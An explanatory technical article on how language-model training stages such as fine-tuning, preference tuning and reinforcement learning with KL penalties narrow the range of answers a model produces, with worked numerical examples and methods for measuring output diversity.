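# How training narrows the options an AI system considers, and how to measure it

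## What an AI system's options are and which stages of training shape them

An AI system can usually respond to a situation in more than one way. A chatbot can reach the same answer by different methods. A game-playing system can choose from a list of legal moves. An agent, which is a program that uses a language model to act through software tools, can look something up, ask a question or act at once. Training changes how likely each response is and makes some very rare. Narrowing is when training reduces the variety of what the system produces. Papers on language models also call it mode collapse or diversity collapse.

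### From tokens to answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the scores, token i gets

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

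where T is a setting called the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for an imaginary customer-support agent with four possible next steps: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a clarifying question, or deny the request. With scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities come to 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

A decoding method then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so looking up the order is chosen about 64 times in 100. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes the probabilities for the next one. A lower temperature sharpens the probabilities and a higher one flattens them. In the support example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the first step, looking up the order, to 0.869 and cuts that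 of the last step to 0.001, while a temperature of 2 gives them 0.453 and 0.079. Temperature changes neither the ranking nor the model. Developers mostly find a temperature by trial and error for each application, according to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, so two systems can differ in variety for reasons unrelated to training.

Other settings remove options entirely. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is meant to avoid nonsense, but it can also remove valid continuations. In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt gives the example of a text that begins "My name". The word "is" has more than 95 percent of the probability, so setting p to 0.95 removes "was" along with the nonsense.

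The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of only twenty tokens. Nearly every sequence that makes sense means the same as some other sequence, so a useful description of a model's behaviour has to group sequences by meaning.

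### A problem with four approaches

One example task is to find the smallest value of x² − 6x + 11. The answer is 2, at x = 3, and there are at least four ways to find it. The probabilities in the table are made-up round numbers for a base model, which is a language model that has had its first training on text but no fine-tuning.

| Approach | What the solution does | Probability |
|---|---|---|
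| A, completing the square | rewrites the expression as (x − 3)² + 2, which cannot fall below 2 | 0.40 |
| B, calculus | sets the derivative, 2x − 6, to zero | 0.30 |
| C, vertex formula | puts a = 1 and b = −6 into x = −b / 2a | 0.20 |
| D, symmetry | finds that x = 0 and x = 6 both give 11, and tries the midpoint | 0.10 |

Suppose also that the model always reaches the correct answer, whichever approach it starts. Its accuracy would remain 100 percent even if training moved almost all of the probability to A, so a test that checks only the final answer cannot detect the change.

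An option is one distinct answer, approach, action or plan, after merging the variants that count as the same. How many options there are depends on the rule for merging. If solutions with the same final answer count as the same, the table contains one option, the number 2. Grouping by method gives four, although a strict mathematician might merge C with A, since completing the square is one way to derive the vertex formula. The probability of an option is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that belong to it.

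The approach with the largest such sum may not be the one that greedy decoding produces. Suppose that solutions by completing the square start with one of three words, with probabilities 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10, while every solution by calculus starts with "Differentiate", with probability 0.30. Greedy decoding then always produces a solution by calculus, even though completing the square is more probable, at 0.40 in total.

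A model's option set consists of the options it produces with more than a stated probability in a given situation. The base model's option set contains all four approaches at a threshold of 0.05 and all but D at 0.15. The description of the situation should include the prompt and the decoding settings. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) apply the same kind of threshold to whole questions. They count a question as accessible if the model's chance of giving a verified correct response, under stated decoding settings, exceeds a small number ε. Given a threshold and a merging rule, breadth can be measured by counting the options in the set.

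### From answers to actions and plans

In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and reward, a policy is the rule that gives each possible output or action its probability in a situation. A thermostat's actions, for example, are switching the heater on and off. What counts as an action depends on the level of description, so the same language model is at once a policy over tokens, responses and approaches. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of language-model training, notes that the usual set-up treats the entire response to a prompt as one action.

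An agent adds an outer loop around the model's text generation. The model writes some text, a program interprets the text as an action, a tool carries out the action, and the result goes into the next prompt. Two runs of the support agent can match on every token until they name a tool, when one looks up the order and the other escalates the case. After that, the two runs have different information. The probability of a plan, meaning a sequence of actions the agent carries out, is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each response. Training changes only the policy's probabilities. A plan can also stop appearing in the agent's runs because a database or a customer no longer responds in the way the plan requires.

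### The stages of training

Developers train language models in stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model family, describes a typical order: pretraining, two further rounds of training on text, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

Pretraining rewards a model for assigning high probability to the token that comes next in a very large body of text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Hewitt argues that this encourages a model to hedge by leaving a little probability on almost every token. The resulting base model continues text rather than answering questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given a question about the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

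Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to assign high probability to the tokens in chosen example responses. It uses the same loss as pretraining, except that developers usually exclude the prompt's tokens from it so that the model learns to produce answers rather than questions. All training after pretraining, starting with SFT, is called post-training.

Preference tuning rewards the response that a judge, either a person or another model, preferred over one that the judge rejected. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to score responses, then train the language model to earn high scores. The probability that response i is preferred to response j is 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))), where r is a response's score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Lambert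 stresses that, unlike supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning evaluates each response as a whole and also shows the model what to avoid.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards the model's own attempts when a program finds the result correct, for instance by comparing a number with the known answer. One common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples a group of attempts at each question and, as *WildTrace* (2026) describes it, rates each attempt against the others in its group. Both kinds of reinforcement learning often include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy's probabilities from moving away from those of a reference model, commonly the model as it stood when the stage began.

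*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives a small example of how these stages fit together. It trained the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then two rounds of RLVR, starting each stage from the model the previous one produced. In the RLVR rounds, the reward was ten times the checking program's score, and the KL penalty had a weight of 0.01.

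Real pipelines often repeat or mix training stages. Lambert describes how DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, went from a first supervised stage to large-scale RLVR, then back to supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, and then to a second, mixed round of reinforcement learning. The developers drew much of the second supervised set from the model that RLVR had just produced, so fine-tuning on it could pass on whatever options were still common after RLVR. For several 2026 models, developers train multiple specialist models and then use them all to teach one final model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, also finds that recent systems mix methods that the literature used to discuss separately. Post-training tends to concentrate probability on fewer options, but researchers can safely attribute this to the SFT stage or the RL stage only if the developer has published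 the training sequence.

### Gone, very improbable, or not the default

If a trained model attempts the problem in the table twenty times and never produces the symmetry argument, saying that it has "lost" the argument could mean at least three different things.

An option may be gone, meaning that no amount of sampling would produce it. Training alone does not reduce an option's probability to exactly zero. Wu and colleagues point out that softmax with finite scores gives every token a positive probability, and therefore every finite answer that the rules of generation permit. Other steps can create an exact zero, such as top-p sampling or removing a tool from an agent's list. If the first token settled the approach in the four-approach problem, top-p sampling at 0.90 would keep A, B and C, whose probabilities add up to exactly 0.90, and D could never appear, even from the untouched base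 model. People also call an option gone when the model lacks the ability it requires, though such a model might still produce the right text by luck. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) compares ways to deliberately leave a model without an ability, including omitting a topic's documents from the training data and disabling the parameters that carry the capability.

The option may instead be very improbable. If a single sample produces it with probability s, then n independent samples produce it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. At the base model's probability of 0.10, twenty samples would include the symmetry argument at least once 88 percent of the time. If training had lowered that probability to 0.001, twenty samples would include it only 2 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of seeing it would take about 3,000 samples. Twenty samples without the argument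 are decent evidence that its probability has fallen below 0.10, but almost no evidence that it has vanished. The difference between very rare and absent hardly matters to a user who reads only one answer.

The third possibility is that D is just not the default, and asking for it is enough. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) uses a test of this kind. The researchers suspected that a model had lost the ability to hold back advice, so they reran the same conversations with an added instruction to reflect and validate, and not to advise unless asked. They reasoned that a single instruction could not restore an ability the model had really lost. A failed instruction would not show that the ability was gone, since the instruction may just be a poor one, and the researchers say that the test cannot identify training as the cause. *Boundary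 Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants* (2026) makes a related distinction between a habit that yields when the user asks for something else and a habit that persists. The persistent habit is the more serious restriction, even if the two look identical under an ordinary prompt.

These claims can overlap. Adding "use the symmetry of the curve" to the prompt creates a new situation with its own option set. D's probability may be close to 1 in that situation and still be 0.001 under the plain prompt. Anyone who claims that an option is missing therefore has to specify the prompt.

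### What a model produces and what it considers

Sampling measures what a model produces. It is harder to establish whether the model considered something else along the way, partly because "considers" covers two things. A reasoning model writes a long working text before its final answer, where it may try calculus, abandon it and finish by completing the square. That attempt is ordinary output, so anyone with access to the working text can count it. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls this sort of planning explicit, and calls planning implicit if it exists only in the hidden activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes before each token.

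Language models do seem to represent implicit alternatives. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Representations of both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. The model ended the line in "rabbit", but when the experimenters suppressed the features for that word, it ended the line in "habit". *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) calls a system branch-aware if it maintains several possible continuations before committing to one.

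None of this means that the network deliberates as a person would. Hydari and Iqbal stress that one pass through a standard model applies the same layers in the same order and does not search or branch at random. Activations can carry information about an alternative even if no procedure compares the alternatives. They can also carry information that does not affect the output, so *Where's the Plan?* (2026) sets two standards of evidence. Under the weaker one, a researcher must be able to read the coming rhyme from the activations at a given point. Under the stricter one, replacing those activations with ones from a different rhyme must redirect the line. Only the stricter test shows that the model uses the information. So if D disappears from a model's answers, the activations may still carry information about D, and counting answers cannot show whether they do.

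### Why narrowing can be wanted or unwanted

Training is meant in large part to remove options. A base model can respond to a question about France with a question about Germany, which nobody wants from an assistant, and supervised fine-tuning exists largely to remove that option. Training is also meant to remove options such as a derivation with a sign error, a refund to the wrong customer, or instructions for hurting someone. Wu and colleagues observe that when a task has one correct answer, concentrating probability on that answer is useful.

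Training can also suppress valid alternatives, and accuracy on familiar problems need not fall when it does. Approach B is little help to a pupil who hasn't learned derivatives, however reliably the model carries it out. The alternatives also matter if the question changes slightly, for example to finding the smallest value of |x − 3| + 2. There is no square to complete, the vertex formula doesn't apply, and setting the derivative to zero finds nothing because the derivative doesn't exist at the minimum. Of the four correct approaches, only D, the symmetry argument, still works unchanged, although it was the least probable. Both x = 0 and x = 6 give 5, so the minimum is at their midpoint, x = 3, where the value is 2.

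## How training concentrates a model on fewer options

Training can make the symmetry argument in the four-approach problem rare, even though the argument is correct and nobody marks it wrong. Several mechanisms have this effect, and one training run can combine them. The arithmetic is easiest if we treat each approach as a single token with its own score. In a real language model, an approach covers many texts that all depend on the same parameters, so the formulas describe the direction of the effect better than its exact size.

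### Imitating examples

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both minimise a loss called cross-entropy. If q(i) is the share of training examples that use option i, and π(i) is the model's probability for it, the loss is

−Σᵢ q(i) log π(i).

The loss is smallest when π equals q, meaning the model reproduces the mix in the examples. Suppose the data contain a single solution to the problem, which completes the square. Then q(A) is 1 and the loss is −log π(A). This is 0.92 at the base model's probability of 0.40, 0.01 at a probability of 0.99, and zero only at a probability of 1. A small training step changes each option's logit, the score that goes into softmax, in proportion to q(i) − π(i). For the base model, this difference is +0.6 for A and −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 for B, C and D, so A's logit rises and the others fall. Calculus loses probability here only because the data contain no example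 of it.

The same loss preserves breadth if the examples have it. With a hundred solutions to the problem, divided 40, 30, 20 and 10 among the approaches, the best fit is the base model's own mix, and with twenty-five of each the best fit is broader than the base model. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) puts this in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q ‖ π) = Σᵢ q(i) log(q(i) / π(i)),

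which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising this quantity, and it grows without limit as the model drops an option that the data contain. It grows slowly, though. If a tenth of the solutions use symmetry, a model that gives symmetry a probability of 0.05 pays about 0.02 in extra loss, and one that gives it a probability of one in a million pays only about 1.06. Options that the examples leave out have no such protection.

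Fine-tuning sets often have one response per prompt but many similar prompts. If 40 percent of a thousand similar problems are solved by completing the square, and nothing in the wording predicts which ones, the best estimate for a new problem is still a 40 percent chance of that method. A model trained long enough to memorise the pairs can become nearly certain on each of them. The argument that imitation narrows a model on new problems therefore holds only if most examples use one approach or the model's certainty on memorised examples carries over to new ones. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that the same sequence of training stages gave different diversity outcomes with different data.

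Researchers often describe imitation as "mode covering", since it penalises a model for missing any cluster of answers in the target. Lambert points out that the target is the new data, which need not include what the model could do before. In his account, imitation can pull probability away from old behaviour to cover the new examples, while reinforcement learning can adjust one behaviour without changing the others.

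### Earning reward while staying near a reference model

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty replaces the examples with a reward. It looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = Σᵢ π(i) r(i) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(i) is the reward for option i, π_ref is the reference model and β is the weight of the penalty. Raising π(i) slightly changes J at the rate r(i) − β log(π(i) / π_ref(i)) − β. At the best policy this rate must be the same for every option, because otherwise shifting a little probability from one option to another would improve J. Solving for π(i) gives

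π*(i) = π_ref(i) exp(r(i) / β) / Z,

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) adds a useful identity: any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β KL(π ‖ π*). The optimum is therefore unique, and training on this objective amounts to matching the distribution π*.

Suppose a reward model scores the four approaches at 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, perhaps because it slightly favours tidy algebra.

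| Approach | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, completing the square | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.456 | 0.852 |
| B, calculus | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.280 | 0.086 |
| C, vertex formula | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| D, symmetry | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.076 | 0.004 |

With the weaker penalty, D falls from one answer in ten to one in 250. Its reward is only 0.2 below A's, but that gap is four times β, so training multiplies the original 4-to-1 ratio of A to D by e⁴, or about 55.

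In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, accepted at ICLR 2026, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this formula to work out what policy would result if training solved the problem perfectly. They conclude that under common settings the policy would be narrow. With β at 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers that were equally probable before training makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A better optimiser or more computing power would not help, because the narrow policy is the correct solution to the problem as posed.

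Their second result concerns equal rewards, the usual case in RLVR, where every correct answer earns 1. For two options with the same reward, the exponential factors cancel:

π*(i) / π*(j) = π_ref(i) / π_ref(j).

Changing β makes no difference to this ratio. If all four approaches earn 1.0, the optimum is the base model, with symmetry still at 0.10. Suppose that on a different problem the base model gives probability 0.5 to A and 0.1 to B, which are both correct, and 0.4 to C, which is wrong. With a weak penalty, C loses nearly all its probability, and A and B rise to about 0.83 and 0.17, still a ratio of five to one. *SAGE* (2026) calls this effect "low-density suppression", which is a little strong, since B gains probability, though not relative to A. The optimum under equal rewards therefore explains why reinforcement learning fails to restore rare valid options, but not why it would make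 them rarer relative to common ones.

The steep losses in the table also depend on the reward being graded, as a reward model's scores are, because the exponential penalty on small differences applies only then. If 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 were instead the approaches' success rates under a pass-or-fail checker, every correct text would earn 1 and every wrong text 0. The optimum would keep the correct texts in their old proportions, and the approaches' shares would be about 0.43, 0.29, 0.19 and 0.09.

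The formula describes the end point of training, but developers usually stop earlier. A large enough β keeps the policy close to the reference, but also preserves the reference's mistakes. A reward can also favour rare options. In the table, D would become as likely as A if its reward were about 0.07 higher than A's, which is β times the logarithm of 4. GX-Chen and colleagues base a remedy on such reward adjustments.

 

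*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every option with a positive reference probability keeps a positive probability. That probability can still become very small, as it does for D, at 0.004.

Researchers disagree about how much the direction of the KL divergence contributes to the loss of diversity. The usual penalty is the reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which mainly discourages outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. The forward divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), penalizes the policy for giving too little probability to outputs the reference produces. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of diversity to the reverse divergence, which lets a model concentrate on some regions of its target distribution and neglect the rest.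 GX-Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that this happens when a model is too inflexible to match the target, and that the target's shape matters more because a flexible model can match it under either divergence.

The example with four approaches partly supports both sides. With a forward penalty and the same β of 0.05, the optimal probabilities are 0.779, 0.119, 0.080 and 0.022. Symmetry is more than five times as likely as under the reverse penalty, but A is still by far the most likely, and approaches with equal rewards keep the same probability ratios as in the reference model. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two penalties on a small Qwen model and got better results in mathematics with the reverse one. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that the forward penalty kept entropy higher than was useful.

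GX-Chen's group also tested the theory on a task with two right answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. The equal-reward formula doesn't fully explain this result, because the optimum keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that ratio was already extreme, the runs narrowed further than the objective required, and any run that settled on 2 shifted towards the answer the base model gave less often. Something in the training process must have added to the narrowing.

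The effect was also much weaker on open-ended chat. After ordinary reinforcement learning on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average number of distinct kinds of answer went from 4.01 to between 3.88 and 3.96, a change well within the margin of error. The answers became somewhat less varied in meaning but more varied in wording.

### Learning from the model's own attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model mostly learns from options it already tries. Leave out the KL penalty and write p(i) for the current probability of option i. The expected reward is then the sum of p(i) r(i), and its average over the model's attempts is r̄. Under softmax, raising option i's logit by a small amount adds p(i)(1 − p(i)) to its own probability per unit and takes p(i)p(j) from each other option j. Adding up the effects on expected reward gives the expected change in the logit, apart from the learning rate:

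p(i) (r(i) − r̄).

In the example, the model picks A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0.4. A and B are correct and C is wrong, so the average reward is 0.6. A's logit changes by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, B's by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and C's by 0.4 × (−0.6) = −0.24. A and B get the same reward, but A's logit rises five times as fast because the model samples A five times as often.

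The gap compounds over many small steps. B's probability first rises to about 0.101, then declines. When C has fallen to 0.039, A is at 0.908 and B is at 0.053. Accuracy has risen from 60 to 96 percent, but B, the second correct option, is about half as likely as it was at the start.

Any mixture of A and B earns the maximum expected reward, so expected reward alone does not determine the mix. Adding the KL penalty settles it, and at the resulting optimum B would return to a fifth of A's probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes maximising expected reward as the source of the pressure to collapse, and the penalty as only opposing that pressure and needing careful tuning.

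The argument depends on the factor p(i) in the update. A rule that corrected for how often the model tries each option would raise A's and B's logits equally and preserve the ratio of their probabilities. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a forum essay, also attributes mode collapse to the update rule. It proposes a rule that stops reinforcing an action once the model's predictions of future value account for the reward.

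Real training also uses small groups of attempts, so chance affects which options appear. An option with probability 0.01 appears at least once in a group of eight with probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8 percent. In the other 92 percent of groups, it cannot be rewarded directly, even if it is correct.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, work out when this matters for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which rates each attempt against its group. If every attempt in a group is right, or every attempt is wrong, all the ratings are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The risky groups contain both right and wrong attempts but miss the rare correct option. If μ is the total probability of a correct attempt, τ is the probability of the rare correct option and N is the size of the group, such a group arises with probability

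(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ.

The first term is the chance of missing the rare option. The other two remove the groups in which every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong. With μ at 0.6, the formula gives these values:

| Attempts per group | Rare option at 0.10 | Rare option at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| 128 | below 0.001 | 0.28 |

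The model often learns nothing from very small groups, and very large groups usually include the rare option. The risk of losing that option is therefore greatest with medium-sized groups, which developers often use because larger ones take more compute.

Suppose a group contains A and C but not B. In the simplified update that Plyusov and colleagues analyse, A's logit changes by +0.25, C's by −0.20 and B's by −0.05, up to a common factor. The total probability of a correct answer rises while B's falls. GRPO's ratings sum to zero within a group, which would remove the direct change to B's logit in this simple setting. B would still lose a little probability, because A, which gains, is more probable than C, which loses.

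Groups that include B can offset these losses on average. But training uses one group at a time, and an option that has become rarer is less likely to appear in the next group, so early losses due to chance can lead to further losses. This drift could explain why some runs in the 1-or-2 experiment went beyond the base model's ratio, though GX-Chen and colleagues did not test that explanation.

A simulation in *F-GRPO* with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct, follows the predicted pattern. The total probability of correct actions rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small subset of them. A group size of 131,072 preserved nearly all the correct actions. The researchers caution that the group sizes at which the outcome changes depend on the starting distribution, and that the specific values do not carry over to language models.

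Their experiments with real models are consistent with the theory but less direct. On a set of competition mathematics problems, groups of eight gave better results than groups of two when the model had one attempt, but worse results when it had 256. Rare correct solutions may have disappeared, or the model may have improved on some problems at the expense of others. The researchers' maze experiment shows that success over many attempts can fall even when each maze has only one correct path.

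In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied words that often begin a new line of reasoning, such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps". GRPO training made low-probability uses of these words much less common. The researchers attribute this to excessive penalties, because a rare word that occurs in a failed attempt is penalized along with the rest of the attempt. Rewarding entropy across the board also raised the probability of irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine", and performance collapsed sooner.

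### Judges who favour familiar text

Equal rewards leave the reference ratios unchanged, but rewards may be unequal because people judging responses may give slightly higher marks to those that sound familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it would narrow a model even with a perfect reward model and a perfect optimiser. They draw on psychological findings that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to process.

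Their model of the reward is

r(i) = r_true(i) + α log π_ref(i),

plus a noise term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels out. Here r_true is the real quality of a response, and its log-probability under a base model stands in for familiarity. Substituting this into the optimum for a KL-penalised reward gives

π*(i) ∝ π_ref(i)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(i) / β).

Any positive α raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If the four approaches are equally good and α equals β, the power is 2 and the probabilities become 0.533, 0.300, 0.133 and 0.033. If α is three times β, they become 0.723, 0.229, 0.045 and 0.003. Training therefore shifts probability toward the most familiar approach even when all four are equally good, whereas it would preserve the base model's mix if α were zero.

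*Verbalized Sampling* tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the response that a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

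This is good evidence that raters' scores correlate with familiarity, but weaker evidence that familiarity affects the scores. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable. A developer also cannot put 0.57 directly into the formula, because the test used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. The units of a helpfulness score may also differ from those of the reward in training.

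The argument would fail if raters didn't care about familiarity or if they valued originality, and a large enough difference in real quality can outweigh the bias. It also doesn't directly apply to RLVR, because a program checks the answers and human taste plays no part. Where the argument holds, it applies to DPO as well as to reinforcement learning, because DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

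### Chat templates and output formats

The range of answers a model gives can also depend on the formatting around a request. Chat systems put special markers around each message to show who is speaking, and fine-tuning repeats these markers across many examples. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the markers become a cue for the narrow style of answer that followed them in training.

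One study compared the full chat template with the bare instruction on five fine-tuned models and nine tasks, without changing the models' parameters. In one test, the researchers asked a model for random news 1,024 times. The bare instruction produced varied topics, including sport, health and politics, while the template produced mostly science stories. On a story-completion task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's diversity score, based on the average difference in meaning between responses, was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. The bare instruction gave more variety in 41 of the 45 model-task combinations. The exceptions included Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on news and books.

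The researchers then tested altered versions of the template. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones increased variety only modestly. Removing them but keeping the plain words "user" and "assistant" increased it more, though the bare instruction still gave the most variety. With the full template, entropy was also lower early in the response, which fits the idea that the model settles on a direction sooner.

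Because the parameters stayed the same, the missing variety was still available under another prompt. One weakness of the comparison is that, without the template, a model may treat the instruction as a document to continue and go off task, which a score based on differences in meaning counts as variety. The explanation also assumes that fine-tuning tied the narrow style to the template. A model trained on the same answers without a template could be just as narrow under a bare instruction, and there would be no reason to expect a template to narrow a model trained on varied answers inside it.

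Asking for machine-readable output can also narrow a model's answers. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) found less variety when models answered in a structured format than in ordinary prose, and attributed most of the difference to training models to use tools. The loss matters for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as recommendations, simulated surveys or an agent's choice of tool, but not for tasks with one right answer, such as copying the date from an invoice.

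## How to sample a model and count its options

To show that training narrowed a particular model, a researcher has to estimate its option set before and after training. Usually the only way to do this is to sample many answers and group them. The result depends on what the researcher counts, which prompts and sampling settings they use, which answers they treat as the same, and what they compare the result with. A poor choice on any of these can hide a real loss of options or suggest a loss that didn't happen.

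### What to count, and on which prompts

Exact wording is the easiest unit to count because a program can compare texts without judgement, but almost every long answer then counts as unique. Final answers are also easy to compare, though comparing them misses differences in method. Ideas and approaches are closer to what people usually mean by an option, but somebody has to decide where one stops and the next begins. For an agent, the natural unit is often the action.

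Counting the wrong unit can reverse a result. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) count two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, in how they set up the problem, or in viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. They had people apply this definition to 80 pairs of solutions, then compared those judgments with two automatic measures of the distance between solutions. One was based on shared word pairs and the other on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning. Both sometimes put solutions with the same approach far apart and solutions with different approaches close together. Correct solutions to the same problem share a median of about 61 percent of their words, whatever the approach. Light rewording, such as writing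 mx − y + b = 0 for y = mx + b, was also enough to put two solutions with the same approach further apart than two with different approaches.

The same researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics and counted the distinct approaches in sets of 16 correct solutions. The average was 2.30 for the base model and 1.79 after training with GRPO. When the training also rewarded varied wording, the wording stayed varied but the average number of approaches fell further, to 1.52. About 81 percent of the late gain in textual variety under that training came from pairs of solutions that shared an approach. One way to check whether a diversity score is measuring wording rather than approaches is to paraphrase a fixed set of solutions and see whether the score rises.

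Each prompt needs to have several valid answers, since otherwise a model that keeps giving the same answer may just be correct. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 such prompts for *NoveltyBench*, including requests to roll an imaginary die, name a capital city in Africa, tell a riddle and recommend a car. They added 1,000 requests from real conversations, using GPT-4o to select those that allow varied answers. On 100 requests that they also labelled by hand, GPT-4o's labels matched theirs 85 percent of the time. Prompts from real use are more representative, but some of those selected will have only one good answer.

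For mathematics, Lee and colleagues used a stricter filter. One model proposed four approaches to each problem, a smaller model had to reach the correct answer with each, and a judge checked that the surviving approaches were really different. They kept 469 problems with at least three surviving approaches. This filter ensures that the alternatives work, but it also excludes problems whose alternatives only a stronger model could carry out.

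It also helps to choose the prompts before looking at any results. Jiang and colleagues claimed that 25 models, asked for a metaphor involving time, produced just two main clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined this claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), using twelve topics they had chosen in advance. Responses from the same model were more alike on time than on any of the other eleven topics, so a reader who saw only the time example would overestimate how alike responses generally are.

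### Temperature, sample size and discarded answers

The models being compared need the same sampling settings. Sampling at temperature 1 with no truncation shows the probabilities that training produced. A product's own settings better show what its users see, but they mix the effects of training and decoding. Top-p sampling at 0.9 is common in this research, but it can hide the rare options that matter in a study of narrowing. It can hide symmetry even in the base model. After the reward step with the weak KL penalty, the four approaches had probabilities of 0.852, 0.086, 0.058 and 0.004, so top-p sampling could hide the vertex formula too.

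Each answer should also come from a fresh conversation, because a model can avoid repeating earlier answers that are in its context. When Zhang, Diddee and colleagues kept the earlier answers in context and asked for a different one each time, variety rose sharply. That method measures how varied a model's answers can be on request rather than how varied they are by default.

Studies commonly draw between 10 and 50 answers per prompt, then discard the broken ones, because a garbled answer can look like a new option. The comparison should then use the same number of remaining answers from each model. If a trained model solves a problem in 40 of 50 attempts and the base model in 10, the trained model has four times as many chances to show a rare correct approach, which could make its range of options look wider.

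### Deciding which answers are the same

*NoveltyBench* treats two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule, trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the remaining 100. They report an accuracy of 79 percent in the main text and 71 percent in an appendix.

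The program then groups the answers one at a time. It compares each new answer with a random member of each existing group, adds it to the first group that matches, and starts a new group if none does. Suppose the classifier has a one in five chance of misjudging each pair, independently and whether or not the answers match. A model that gives the same answer ten times would then get an average count of about 2.0 groups, and a model that gives ten different answers would get about 5.5. Real errors aren't independent, so these figures are only a guide. They suggest that classifier errors raise low counts and lower high ones, and that a count of two groups in ten answers may be hard to distinguish from complete repetition.

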